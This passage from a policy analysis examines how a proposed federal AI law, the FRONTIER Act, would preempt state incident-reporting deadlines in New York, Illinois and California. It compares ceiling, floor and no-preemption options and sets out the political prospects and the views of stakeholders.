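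None of these protects the state incident deadlines, which target AI developers directly. But California's public nuisance and unfair competition claims against OpenAI rest on generally applicable law, so the bill would not end that suit. New York's financial regulator could also keep its separate 72-hour cybersecurity rule. A state might still get some incident reports by requiring any company that sells it an AI system to report incidents under the contract.

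#### Two gaps in the federal replacement

The preemption clause covers more developers than the federal reporting duty. States could not impose new reporting duties for incidents involving any AI model, but developers would owe federal reports only for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For example, a state could not require reports about a dangerous model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, and no federal rule would require them either. The Under Secretary could raise the 10^26 threshold by regulation but not lower it.

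The other gap is temporary. Preemption would begin as soon as the bill became law, but the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up the system for receiving reports. If the president signed the bill on 1 March 2027, the system might not open until 28 August. On the broad reading of "new", a developer whose stolen model injured someone in April would have no state deadline and perhaps nowhere to file the federal report. Congress should delay preemption until the federal system is working.

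### Trahan's floor and the November elections

On 19 November 2026 Trahan released a new section-by-section summary that changes section 9(b) to floor preemption. The bill would preempt state laws weaker than its own requirements and leave more protective ones in force. She had not released the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast, and it does not appear to have come out in the first days of December. Until it does, nobody outside the drafting process can check the most important details, such as the test for comparing a state law with the federal one.

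Lau and colleagues noted on 1 December that Politico had reported Trahan might advance the new version without Obernolte, who had not yet agreed to the changes. The revision would also expand incident reporting, which could make the federal trigger even wider.

As of September, LegiScan showed no action on H.R. 9925 since the House referred it to two committees on the day it was introduced. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will expire and Trahan would have to introduce it again.

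She will have a friendlier House. Democrats won at least 259 seats there and 56 in the Senate, which makes a federal ceiling less likely and gives a floor a realistic chance of passing the House. A floor would still need at least four Republican votes in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. If President Trump vetoed the bill, Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him, or at least 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if every member voted. Trump has spent a year trying to displace state AI laws and may not support a bill that protects the strictest ones.

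At a Washington panel on 1 December, neither Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker from Utah, nor EPIC's director, Alan Butler, expected a comprehensive federal law within a year, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. On the other side of the debate, Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, expected some federal movement but doubted that it would be comprehensive. New York's 72-hour deadline will therefore probably apply for much of 2027 at least.

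### A seven-day federal deadline under each option

This table uses a hypothetical federal deadline of seven days, which falls between the two state deadlines, because the FRONTIER Act's 72 hours equals New York's deadline and would hide much of the difference between the options. The federal rule is assumed to cover the same incidents as the state laws, with its deadline running from when the developer learns the facts. As in the March example, the developer learns of the patient's injury at 09:00 on Wednesday 3 March 2027.

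| | Ceiling | Floor | No preemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's 72 hours | Falls | Survives | Remains |
| Illinois's 72 hours | Falls | Survives | Remains |
| California's 15 days | Falls | Gives way | Remains, unless the developer uses a designated federal rule |
| US reports due | Federal agency, 10 March | New York and Illinois, 6 March; federal agency, 10 March | New York and Illinois, 6 March; federal agency, 10 March; California, 18 March |

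A federal ceiling would spare the developer three reports, but officials would learn of the incident four days later than New York requires. A federal floor would spare the developer only the California report, because it would still have to meet the two shortest state deadlines.

Under a floor, Congress would have to explain what "gives way" means for California. The state duty might disappear, so that Cal OES would receive no report, or developers might still have to report to Cal OES, but within seven days. Broadband Breakfast's account of Trahan's summary suggests that the weaker law would disappear. California could then restore the reports to Cal OES by shortening its deadline to less than seven days.

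Without preemption, Cal OES could designate the seven-day rule, but DIGIT probably could not. The FRONTIER Act's actual 72-hour rule would be much more likely to qualify in both states. If Congress passed that rule without section 9(b) and fixed the wording on emergencies, both states could designate it. A developer could then send one report to Commerce and a copy to DIGIT, and would owe separate US reports only in Illinois. This arrangement could give companies most of the convenience of a single federal rule, and states could withdraw their designations if the federal rule became weaker.

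None of these options would change the EU deadlines. Even under a federal ceiling, a developer that had signed the Code would have to write up the March incident several days before the federal report was due.

### Deciding which law is more protective

A federal floor is easy to apply when the laws differ only in their deadlines, but much harder when one law has a shorter deadline and the other covers more events. Suppose the federal rule allows seven days and covers the theft of weights even if nobody is hurt, while New York allows 72 hours but requires an injury. Someone would then have to decide whether New York's law is "more protective".

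One method is to compare the two reporting rules as a whole. A judge might decide that the federal rule protects people better because officials get a warning before anyone is hurt. The federal rule would then preempt New York's rule, including its 72-hour deadline for incidents in which someone has been hurt. Another judge could decide that speed matters more. Neither judge would have an obvious way to weigh four days against an extra category of incident.

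It would be better to compare the rules event by event. A state duty would remain in force wherever it required an earlier report than federal law, or a report that federal law did not require. In the March example, the developer would have to report the theft to the federal agency by 8 March and the injury to New York by 6 March. If California required reports of harmless thefts within 15 days and the federal rule covered only injuries, California's rule would remain in force for the thefts and be preempted for the injuries.

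The drawback is that developers would have to make the comparison during an emergency. They could avoid most of that work by filing everywhere by the earliest deadline, but then the federal law would save them little work.

#### Who would decide

Congress has answered this question differently in other laws. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which covers financial privacy, lets states give consumers greater protection and has the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau determine whether a state law does so. HIPAA's health-privacy rules instead list criteria for deciding whether an individual provision of state law is "more stringent", which courts can apply without waiting for an agency.

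An agency could decide which deadlines apply before any incident, so that developers would know them in advance. The obvious candidate is the Commerce Department, which would receive the federal reports. But Executive Order 14365 directed it to identify "onerous" state AI laws, so states might not trust it to judge theirs fairly. Courts would be more independent, but a developer that learns of an injury on Wednesday can't get a ruling by Saturday. Congress should write the event-by-event test into the statute and leave disputes to the courts.

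#### Why a tie matters

New York could lose its reporting rule even under a floor. If Trahan keeps the original 72-hour deadline and the wider federal trigger, New York's rule will be no faster than the federal one and will cover fewer incidents, so it would be hard to call it "more protective". DIGIT would then stop receiving mandatory incident reports unless New York dropped its injury requirement, shortened its deadline or otherwise went further than Congress. A floor that also preserved *equally* protective state laws would avoid this, but developers would still have to send the same report to several offices.

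### Arguments over a single national rule

CCIA wants companies to be able to follow one standard in all 50 states. Schruers told the December panel that inconsistent rules are especially costly for smaller businesses and that states could define AI products differently. "Preemption for its own sake is not really an objective," he said, according to Keith. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, 131 of which became law.

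CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast pointed out that the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is of little use for estimating the cost of incident reports. The worry about conflicting definitions is more relevant, but for now California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident the same way.

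Butler accepts that a federal law could bring consistency. He thinks Congress should match the strongest protections that states have adopted and let courts resolve any direct conflicts. For incident deadlines, that would mean a limit no longer than the 72 hours in New York and Illinois. The FRONTIER Act meets that standard and has a wider reporting trigger. In July, however, it left no room for states to improve on the federal rule later, which is how the 72-hour deadline came about. If Congress had adopted California's 15 days in 2025 and barred stricter state rules, New York could not have set a shorter deadline.

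Fiefia agrees that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but he opposes a long freeze on state laws. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he told the panel, criticising a limit in the June draft. His objection applies more strongly to the July bill, because its preemption clause has no end date and the Under Secretary could not extend the bill to smaller models if they became dangerous.

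Fiefia's HB 286 would have required large developers to report safety incidents to a Utah office within 15 days. It cleared a Utah House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast. Fiefia plans to bring it back. If Congress acted first, Section 9(b) as introduced would block the bill's reporting rule on either reading of "new". Under Trahan's floor, the federal 72-hour deadline would probably override a 15-day one, so Fiefia would need a shorter deadline or a wider trigger to keep a reporting rule in Utah.

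OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Microsoft and Anthropic, which supported SB 53 despite preferring federal regulation, have suggested similar ideas for outside evaluators, but that doesn't amount to endorsing the bill or its preemption clause. OpenAI's backing doesn't show whether it would accept a federal floor. The July bill could have let OpenAI file one incident report in the United States, while a floor could leave it filing with New York and Illinois as well.
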